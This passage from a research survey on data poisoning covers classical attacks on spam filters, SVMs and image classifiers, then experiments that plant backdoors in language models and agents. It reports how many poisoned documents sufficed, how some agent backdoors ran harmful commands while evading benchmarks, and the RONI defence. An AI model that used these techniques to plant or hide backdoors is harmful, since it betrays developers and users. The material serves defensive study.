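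### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

Nelson and colleagues could deduce the best attack message because SpamBayes scores each word separately. In most learners, the effect of an added example depends on all the other examples, so an attacker has to search for a good one. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed how to do this search for support vector machines in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). A later survey, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), credits this group with pioneering the approach.

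The attacker's problem contains the defender's problem inside it. If *D* is the honest training data, *p* the added example and *V* a separate set of honest examples that the attacker has collected, the attacker wants to

maximise *L*(*V*, *w*\*) over *p*, where *w*\* is the *w* that minimises *L*(*D* ∪ {*p*}, *w*).

Here *L* is the loss and *w* the classifier's parameters. The inner level is ordinary training. At the outer level, the attacker adjusts the added example so that training produces the worst possible classifier. Biggio and colleagues solved the problem as follows.

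1. Copy an honest example and give it the wrong label.
2. Train the support vector machine on the honest data plus this example.
3. Calculate which small change to the example would most increase the loss on *V*.
4. Make that change, update the classifier, and repeat until the loss stops rising.

The third step is the difficult one, because changing the example also changes the trained classifier. With a support vector machine, the attacker can calculate this change without retraining from scratch, because the solution shifts smoothly when one example moves slightly, as long as the same examples determine the boundary.

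The researchers tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with only 100 training images. In the runs they show, adding one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The false label caused only part of the increase, and the error rose much further as the search altered the image. In one run, the attack began with a 7 labelled as a 1, and the search gradually straightened the 7's lower stroke until the digit looked more like a 1.

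These were example runs on very small training sets, and results varied considerably between random samples. The attacker also knew the training data, which the researchers call generally unrealistic, though they suggest that a similar dataset could be used instead. Biggio and Roli defend such assumptions by arguing that an attacker with full knowledge shows how much damage is possible. But the search finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest one, so the true worst case could be worse. Even in 2026, Sosnin and colleagues' exact solver could determine the worst case only for very small models.

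A simpler search can sometimes do nearly as well. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* mentions a heuristic attack on linear classifiers that had a marked effect and needed less computation. Deep networks were much harder to poison, because it is intractable to calculate how a small change in one training example would affect the whole trained network. According to *MetaPoison* (2020), the classical strategies didn't work on them, and one group concluded in 2017 that neural networks were more resilient to poisoning than other learners.

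### Correctly labelled images that change one prediction

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, avoided the two-level problem by using what a network has already learned. Many developers build image classifiers with a form of transfer learning. They take a public network already trained on a large collection of photographs, keep its early layers fixed, and train only the last layer for their own task. The early layers turn each picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer is a linear classifier on those features. An attacker can download the same public network and compute the exact features of any picture.

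The attack, called feature collision, works like this.

1. The attacker chooses a target, say a photograph of a fish that the finished classifier should call a dog, and a base, which is an ordinary photograph of a dog.
2. A program makes small changes to the base photograph to find the picture *x* that minimises ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖². Here *f* gives a picture's features, *t* is the target and *b* is the base. The first term draws the features towards those of the fish, and the second keeps the picture looking like the original dog.
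3. Whoever labels the training data sees a dog and labels it correctly.
4. Training the last layer moves the boundary so that the altered picture falls on the dog side. The fish has almost the same features, so it ends up on the dog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on a dog-versus-fish classifier with 1,800 clean training images. They ran the experiment 1,099 times with a different target image each time, and adding a single picture to the training data always made the classifier mislabel the target. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The classifier's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, while its accuracy on other images fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The attack still always worked when it was limited to changing each pixel of the added picture by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

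The researchers warn that attackers shouldn't expect a 100% success rate in general. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example perfectly, including the poisoned one. The layer's VC dimension of 2,049 is also larger than the training set, so the theorems on targeted attacks give the defender no guarantee.

The attack became much harder when training could also change the early layers. On a small network that classified CIFAR-10's colour photographs, an attack with one poisoned picture, an altered frog, failed. Training adjusted the early layers until the frog had a frog's features again, and the network still classified the target, an aeroplane, correctly. An attacker makes a poison by finding a flaw in the network's features, and training on the poison repairs that flaw.

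To prevent this, the researchers blended a faint image of the target into each poison, at 30% opacity, and made about 50 poisons from different base pictures. The network then couldn't easily learn features that separated the target from all of them. With 50 poisons, the attack worked about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. When the target was an aeroplane and the poisons were frogs, it worked 53% of the time on random targets and 70% on the aeroplanes that the network had classified with the least confidence before the attack. Fifty pictures are 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training set. However, the network had already been trained on clean data, and the experiment trained it for only ten more passes through the data.

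Two later papers tried to relax these conditions. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the victim's network. Its convex polytope attack surrounds the target in feature space with several poisons, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. A linear classifier that puts all the poisons in one class must then put the target there too. *MetaPoison* returned to the two-level problem with an approximation that works for deep networks, and it reports the first successful clean-label attacks on networks trained from scratch.

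### How results depend on the test set-up

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested how many of these attacks would still succeed after ordinary changes to the experiment. They first repeated four published attacks under close to the original conditions, with 100 trials each and randomly chosen targets. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials and convex polytope in 88%. The other two attacks planted backdoors using images that look correctly labelled. The clean-label backdoor attack, which slightly distorts images before adding a small patch as the trigger, succeeded in 86%. The hidden-trigger attack, which gives normal-looking images the features of images with the patch, succeeded in 69%.

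They then changed one condition at a time.

- The original tests of feature collision and convex polytope had left out data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly flipping and cropping images during training. With it, their success rates fell to 51% and 19%.
- The hidden-trigger attack fell to 18% against ResNet-18, a more widely used network than the one in its original test.
- When the victim's network differed from the one the attacker had used to make the poison, feature collision, convex polytope and the hidden-trigger attack all fell below 20%.
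- Feature collision worked only 7% of the time if the target picture was a mirror image of the one the attacker had prepared for.

The last result matters for attacks on physical objects, because someone who wants a camera system to overlook a particular car can't know the exact picture that the camera will take. Some of the poisoned images were also easier to notice than their creators had suggested. Feature collision made one photograph of a cat unrecognisable, and every attack became less effective when Schwarzschild and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to 8 out of 255.

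The researchers also found that a percentage is a poor measure of the poison budget. When they varied the size of the training set but kept the poisoned share at 1%, success rates changed with no consistent trend. A result such as "1% poison gives 50% success" therefore can't be assumed to hold for a larger or smaller dataset.

They proposed a benchmark that tests all attacks under the same conditions, with the 8-out-of-255 limit, augmentation and random targets. It added two newer attacks: Bullseye Polytope, which refines convex polytope, and Witches' Brew, which uses gradient matching. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) explains gradient matching as a way around the two-level problem. The attacker takes a network with its clean parameters and designs poison whose gradient resembles the one that would produce the wrong answer. The table gives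 success rates in per cent. TinyImageNet is another collection of small photographs, with more classes than CIFAR-10.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer, known network | CIFAR-10, last layer, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, last layer, known network | TinyImageNet, last layer, unknown network | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
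| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The attacker could use 25 poisoned images out of 2,500 for training the last layer on CIFAR-10, 500 for training from scratch on CIFAR-10, and 250 for both kinds of TinyImageNet test. In the 2,500-image sets, the poisoned images replace honest ones, so this isn't strictly injection, though removing 1% of the honest data probably made little difference.

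Attacks that had succeeded in most of their original tests mostly failed here, but I don't find the table reassuring. The two newest attacks did far better than the older ones in several columns, which suggests that the low success rates are due to weak attacks at least as much as to strong networks. The columns for a known network are realistic when a developer builds on a public one, and in those columns Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% and 100% of the time. Even an 8.5% success rate may be enough for some attackers, since someone who poisoned 20 separate models at that rate would expect one or two successes.

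The benchmark covers only attacks whose poisoned examples look correctly labelled and nearly unaltered. It leaves out the simpler backdoor attack, in which examples carry both a visible trigger and a false label, so its low backdoor figures do not measure what an attacker who can choose labels could achieve.

### Why average accuracy is harder to damage

All of the image attacks above on deep networks target one picture or pictures with a trigger. Lowering a deep network's overall accuracy has proved much harder, which is surprising given the SpamBayes results. In 2022, Lu and colleagues built an attack that does this by training a second neural network to generate the poison, taking into account how the victim's parameters will respond to each change. The attack can produce tens of thousands of poisoned images at once, while most earlier methods made them one by one. It was also more effective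 and at least ten times faster.

The damage was still small. When the attacker added 3% poison, a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits lost 1.11 percentage points of accuracy, and ResNet-18 lost 5.54 points on CIFAR-10.

*Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (2021) explains why it isn't feasible for an attacker to get around this by combining many targeted attacks. A deep network is flexible enough to bend its decision boundary around a chosen picture without affecting anything nearby. Targeted attacks rely on this flexibility, but it also keeps the damage local, so each additional wrong answer needs its own poisoned data.

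Accuracy tests therefore do not protect against the most effective attacks. Shafahi and colleagues' classifier lost 0.2 points of accuracy but gave the attacker's chosen answer every time. The same is true of backdoors, according to the 2026 study of supervised learning mentioned earlier.

Attacks on average accuracy have been weak, which could mean that nobody has yet found good ones or that there is a real barrier. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, found evidence for both explanations. They compared poisoning with an attack that edits a network's parameters directly. On one MNIST network, 3% poison changed the parameters by 74% of their original size and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points. A direct edit limited to 50% lowered it by 24.78 points. A fairly small edit can therefore produce very harmful parameters, but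 training on the poisoned data didn't produce them.

The barrier comes from the way training ends. Training settles where the average gradient over all examples is zero, so that no small change in the parameters would reduce the loss. Suppose an attacker wants training to settle at some harmful parameters *w*. The honest examples have an average gradient *g*(honest) there, which pulls training away from *w*, and the poison must cancel it exactly:

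(1 − λ)*g*(honest) + λ*g*(poison) = 0,

where λ is the poison's share of the enlarged training set.

Whether a small λ is enough depends on how hard a single example can pull. In least-squares regression, which predicts a number and penalises the square of the error, a sufficiently extreme example can pull arbitrarily hard, so any λ above zero is enough. The ordinary mean has the same weakness. In logistic regression, a common linear classifier, no example can counter the honest data's pull in the direction of *w* by more than about 0.28. If that pull has a strength of 0.014, the number of poisoned examples must be at least 0.014/0.28, or 5%, of the number of honest ones. Below that threshold, no poison can make training settle at *w*.

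The exact formula is for linear models, but Lu and colleagues also tested the threshold on deep networks, including residual networks like ResNet-18. Their attack, Gradient Canceling, searches for poison that satisfies the equation above. Once the budget passed the threshold, the attack reached its target parameters efficiently, and when those targets were well chosen, it did significantly more damage than earlier attacks. So deep networks had seemed resilient partly because attackers were aiming at the wrong parameters.

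A defender can calculate the threshold without training a model, but only for parameters that have already been specified. Other parameters may do similar harm with less poison, and checking all of them may be computationally infeasible. The threshold holds for every possible poison, including inputs that no real camera or email program would produce. Restricting what the attacker can submit can raise the threshold but not lower it.

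## Experiments on language models

If an attacker has to control a fixed share of a training set, larger sets are harder to poison. For a language model trained on ten trillion tokens, 0.1% is ten billion tokens, or about six million documents of 1,680 tokens each. But if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, a larger training set offers no protection and may contain more places where an outsider can plant them.

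The early experiments on language models did not show whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 attack by Alexander Wan and colleagues on instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses requests paired with good answers. As few as 100 poisoned examples made a model treat arbitrary phrases as negative. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, and then put them through clean post-training. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect, making the models produce gibberish, repeat private instructions,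 or favour a chosen product or false claim. The fourth, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not survive post-training. The gibberish attack worked even at 0.001%, or a million tokens. However, every model was trained on the same amount of text, so a given share always meant the same number of tokens.

### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making good use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. This gave eight combinations of model and training set, with 6 to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned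 documents at random through the text. They repeated every run three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it without post-training. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable to a language model. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

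The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 documents the average increase was above 200 for every model size and every amount of clean text.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. They made up 0.00016% of the largest training set and 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model. The attack was about equally effective on the largest and smallest models, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times higher for the smallest. The backdoor also tended to appear after a similar number of poisoned documents, however much clean text the model had read between them.

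One explanation comes from the Kearns–Li argument, in which the attacker has to match the honest examples of the disputed kind one for one. If a trigger never occurs in ordinary text, there are no honest examples to match, and collecting more ordinary text doesn't add any. This doesn't explain why 100 documents were too few. That is probably because each document changes the model's parameters only slightly, so the model learns the pattern only after training on it many times.

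### What else changes the count

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed training from a copy its developers had saved halfway through and planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

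Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and a dense batch uses up many examples on one update. In another test, they took three copies of Pythia, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and trained them only on poisoned data. Four batches were enough to plant the backdoor in each, so more clean training beforehand didn't make the model more resistant.

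The pattern also held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests if the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They ran similar experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the switch to German, success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. According to a formula they fitted to these results, making the dataset a hundred times larger raises the number needed by only about five. They warn that many other formulas would fit the same data.

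The number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" only with respect to the amount of clean data. It can change a great deal with other settings, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. There is therefore no reason to expect 250 to be right for a different behaviour or training recipe.

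### Clean training after the poison

Once the Pythia backdoor worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they drew no conclusion about the relationship because they had tested only three mixtures. In one case, the extra training also made the backdoor harder to notice, because phrases resembling the trigger sometimes set it off just after poisoning but soon rarely did.

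Clean data had a stronger effect in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came first and 100,000 clean examples followed, Llama's backdoor almost disappeared. But an outsider's examples will usually be scattered through the dataset, and that arrangement worked best for the attacker.

Post-training is a harder test for a pretraining backdoor because it trains the model in a new format and can train directly against the attacker's behaviour. Souly and colleagues simulated this on a small scale by training models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero for Pythia. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. This is encouraging for defenders, but the researchers knew which behaviour to train against, while a developer who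 doesn't suspect a particular backdoor can only train against behaviours that are undesirable in general. Souly and colleagues left open whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

### Agents that keep the backdoor

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poison in the pretraining text survives a complete training process. The attacker could only add documents to that text, and aimed to make the finished agent run a harmful command on its user's computer. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison in the main experiments.

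Each model then went through three stages of clean post-training.

1. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to imitate about 144,000 good responses, roughly half of them involving command-line tools.
2. Preference training taught it to favour the safer of two answers to the same request.
3. Reinforcement learning had it attempt 200 command-line tasks and rewarded the attempts that a program could verify as correct.

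The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. A rare trigger is a string that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. An ordinary trigger is harmless-looking text that occurs naturally in a particular target's work, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after training. The table gives success rates after all three stages, for poison written as ordinary prose. Each figure is an average over three runs, with the range in brackets.

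| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, one try | Rare trigger, any of 32 tries | Rare trigger, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

The highest figure, 92.7%, is the share of test requests for which at least one of 32 tries produced the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker may need only one success. For a single encounter, the relevant figure is 50.9%. With the rare trigger, 32 tries succeeded at least once on 10.5% of requests. If each try had the same 1.8% chance of working on every request, that figure would be about 44%. The successes must therefore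 be concentrated in a minority of requests, and retrying the others would gain the attacker little.

Post-training did very little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model with the ordinary trigger, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries in 92.0% of cases after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. In most runs the backdoor hardly worked before post-training, because the model had not yet learned the format that agents use. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and the backdoor then began to work.

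Safety training may explain why this result differs from the failure of Zhang and colleagues' attack on harmful requests. That training directly teaches a model to refuse such requests, whereas nothing in Hu and colleagues' post-training specifically taught the agent not to run the attacker's command.

The form of the poison also mattered. The successful documents were ordinary prose that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact. Hu and colleagues also tried imitation conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, much as Zhang and colleagues had done. With the largest model, these succeeded at least once in 32 tries for only 3.2% of requests with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one. They suggest that clean post-training overwrites a learned pattern of response more easily than it corrects a false fact, though their experiments don't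 test this explanation. A filter that looks for suspicious conversations would probably miss the more effective prose documents.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. Without the trigger, the finished agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and a clean one averaged 58.3%. A developer who can't find the backdoor can still check an agent's commands before they run.

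### Whether a fixed number is still enough

In Hu and colleagues' 100-billion-token training set, a poisoned share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. They also tried smaller amounts, mostly with the rare trigger. Each row below is a single run except the last, which combines five. An attack again counts as successful if any of 32 tries works after all post-training.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Success |
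|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 to 4 billion, both triggers | 15 to 100 billion | 250 | 0.00005–0.0003% | 0.0% |

The first three rows suggest that success falls sharply as the poison is reduced, but they exaggerate the fall because the first row shows the best of three runs, which averaged 10.5%. The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% with a twentieth of the documents is probably chance, since the difference is about six requests in a thousand.

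Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the data explains the results. The three runs with 50,000 documents had success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, and the run with the highest share of poison had the lowest rate. The attack also succeeded more often on the 1.7-billion-parameter model here than in the main experiment, where it used about ten times as many poisoned documents and its success rate never exceeded 9.4%. Results varied so much between runs that single runs can't settle the question.

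The document counts in the two papers are not directly comparable either. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth as many as Souly and colleagues' 250. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents are a closer match, at 500,000 tokens compared with 420,000. That amount of text reliably made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish, but it made Hu and colleagues' agent run the command on only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 tries. The agent had to learn a more specific behaviour and retain it through post-training, and the comparison doesn't show which of these made the attack harder.

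*SilentCall* (2026) separates the two factors by teaching an agent a backdoor during fine-tuning, with no further training afterwards. Its 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters combined 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples with 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when 750 would have been nearly half of the dataset. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. The poisoned share had no consistent relationship with success, so the count still mattered more than the share for a harder behaviour. However, the necessary count was about ten times what GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to switch to German. The different models and the stricter definition of success could explain part of that gap.

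Poisoning may work differently under other training methods. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on training with human preferences, in which attackers who poisoned less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a universal backdoor, one that works for any harmful request. A developer who relied only on Souly and colleagues' result would have expected a small number of poisoned examples to be enough.

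The evidence for a fixed count is strong when the behaviour is simple, the trigger is absent from clean data and the test comes soon after the poisoning. For complex behaviour that has to survive post-training, 250 short documents were not enough in any of Hu and colleagues' runs. Nobody has established whether the larger number required there would stay the same as training sets grow. To find out, researchers would have to repeat Hu and colleagues' whole process with several document counts and training-set sizes, and run each combination enough times to average out the variation.

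Even a much larger fixed number of poisoned documents would be worrying. Poisoning 0.01% of a training set of ten trillion tokens would require a billion poisoned tokens, whereas Hu and colleagues' 50,000 documents contain only ten million.

### Larger models

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested. All three model sizes in their main experiment trained on the same text, so the extra clean data that larger models normally receive didn't affect the comparison. In Souly and colleagues' main runs, clean data increased with model size, and the attack's success stayed about the same. Perhaps larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets any dilution of the poison by clean data. But training the smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text made little difference,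 so there may not have been much dilution to offset.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) is the most extensive comparison of model sizes. It describes fine-tuning 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each poisoned dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. One set of harmful examples answered dangerous questions, another expressed strong bias against a politician, and a third was meant to teach the model to write insecure code only under a particular condition.

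Larger models learned more of the behaviour from the first two sets. For dangerous questions, the fitted trend implies that a model ten times larger scores about 0.15 higher on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, assuming that the analysis used natural logarithms. Larger models also tended to learn more of the insecure code behaviour, but this trend was not statistically significant after all five passes through the data.

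Google's Gemma 2 models showed the opposite pattern, with larger versions learning less of the harmful behaviour. When they are excluded, the trends for all three datasets become significant at the end of training. The researchers singled out Gemma 2 after seeing the results, which weakens this evidence. They suggest that the exception may be due to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, or to the smallest Gemma 2 being unusually vulnerable.

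Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, found no significant relationship between a model's size and its vulnerability to poisoning across 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. Their attack makes a model mention something of the attacker's choosing, such as a country, whenever it does a particular task, such as writing a poem from a title. It needs no special trigger. Ten poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones produced an average success rate of 38.8% on the targeted task. Every model but one exceeded 70% in its most vulnerable configuration. On other tasks, the chosen item appeared in fewer than 0.5% of responses on average.

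The design of the poison mattered much more than the model's size. Repeating a fixed word five times in each poisoned example, rather than mentioning it once, raised average success from 26.0% to 57.7%. The success rate was 11.4% for 1,000-word poems and 33.7% for 100-word poems. An attack's strength therefore depends on a good deal besides the number of poisoned examples.

Some models also generalized beyond the poisoned examples. When the attacker wanted any year from a chosen range, the ten poisoned examples included only seven different years, but the models produced an average of 39. With people's names, they mostly repeated the few they had seen. Filtering out the exact words in a known poisoned example might therefore miss some of what the model later produces.

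The training method made an even larger difference. Most of Sun and colleagues' experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original parameters fixed and training a small set of additional ones. The average attack success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when they trained all the parameters. They attribute the lower rate to the poison's signal being spread over more parameters. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, and Souly and colleagues had found that a higher learning rate reduces the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from LoRA itself.

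With a few exceptions such as Gemma 2, larger models have been at least as easy to poison as smaller ones, but these results don't support a general law that vulnerability increases with size. Bowen and colleagues also note mixed results in Wan and colleagues' 2023 experiments, where the largest of three models was more vulnerable than the smallest to one attack and less vulnerable to another. The pretraining experiments stop at 13 billion parameters, so conclusions about much larger models are extrapolations.

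### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In all the experiments above, clean data at worst failed to dilute the poison. Clarke and colleagues found cases in which clean data made the poison much stronger. They named the effect homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy increases its power.

The simplest case uses MNIST's handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues took a small network that could already classify the digits and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a small white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The dataset also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the patch was added to images of those other four digits, the network misread them 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the dataset raised this figure to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly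 labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

In the poisoned images alone, the label 7 could be due to the patch or to the digit being between 0 and 4. The clean images rule out the second explanation because they show the same digits with their correct labels. The network therefore relies more on the patch and applies the association to digits that were never poisoned.

The same thing happened in language models. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. When the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered 72.0% of ordinary questions from the named user in German, and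 none from anyone else. The result relies on subliminal learning, a known effect in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs don't show it, provided both began as the same model.

Longer training doesn't explain the increase. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German answers, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0% German answers. When the total was fixed at 30,000 lists, the success rate was 0% with no poisoned lists, 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and 0% when all of them were.

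Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect with no subliminal learning. They trained a model on examples of cheating on how its answers are scored, all under an instruction that encouraged the cheating. They then asked it unrelated questions under that instruction and measured how many answers were misaligned, meaning broadly harmful or hostile. The rate was 4.3% before training and 6.7% after training on 970 poisoned examples with no clean ones. It rose to 15.7% when clean examples under a normal instruction made up 80% of the 970. Under the normal instruction, the model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time, so a test that used only that instruction would not have detected the change.

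They propose a simple statistical model of how this works. If there are *n*(p) poisoned and *n*(c) clean examples, the share of the unwanted trait that appears when the trigger is present is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*(p) + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*(c))).

Here *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The trigger is a small detail, so *c* is much larger than *a*.

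With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a value of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. With only 250 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data can raise it above about 14%. The formula therefore also accounts for why a minimum number of poisoned examples is needed, which was about 500 for the German backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter model. It doesn't account for one model that learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

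Clean data has to resemble the poison to have this effect. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers reduced the German responses to zero. In the cheating experiment, general instruction data raised misalignment to only 9.7%.

Some of the experiments on counts already included this kind of contrast. In Souly and colleagues' tests on harmful requests, every poisoned example had a matching clean one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. Enlarging the rest of the dataset did not change the ratio between the two. *SilentCall* found that clean data kept its backdoor conditional on the trigger, and that a model trained on too little clean data was easy to catch. An attacker who adds only poison may therefore benefit from clean examples that the developer supplies.

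Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, mostly with LoRA, and did not test pretraining. The effect could be weak in pretraining, because adding clean data began to reduce the attack's success once batches averaged less than one poisoned example, and a few hundred poisoned documents in a web-scale training set would be much rarer than that. The risk is more immediate for a developer who buys fine-tuning data and tests each purchase separately. Such a test on the 5,000 number lists would have found no German answers, although the same lists produced a working backdoor once they were combined with the developer's own clean data.

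## Experiments on defences

Developers can act against poisoned data at several points. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after training. Developers can also limit what a finished model can do.

### Measuring what each example does

The Berkeley researchers who attacked SpamBayes also built a defence for it, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which discards any training message that makes the filter noticeably worse. Nelson tested RONI.

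1. From mail with trusted labels, draw 100 messages for training and another 100 as a quiz.
2. Train one filter on the training messages and a second on the same messages plus the suspect one.
3. Compare the two filters' accuracy on the quiz.
4. Repeat this with two more draws and average the results.
5. Reject the suspect message if it lowers accuracy far more than ordinary messages do. Nelson set the limit at three standard deviations below the median change for 50 ordinary messages.

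RONI worked very well against the dictionary attack. When messages containing the 90,000-word Usenet list made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000, the filter classified only 47% of legitimate mail correctly. RONI rejected every attack message, and accuracy on legitimate mail rose to 95%. It also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. With no attack under way, that lowered accuracy on legitimate mail from 97% to 95%, but the share of spam the filter recognised rose from 80% to 87%.

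RONI mostly failed to stop the focused attack, which targets one future message. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target, RONI removed only 25% of the attack messages, and the filter still misclassified 79% of the targets. The quiz messages had little in common with the target, so the damage didn't show up in the quiz. RONI would also miss a backdoor, because the quiz messages don't contain the trigger.

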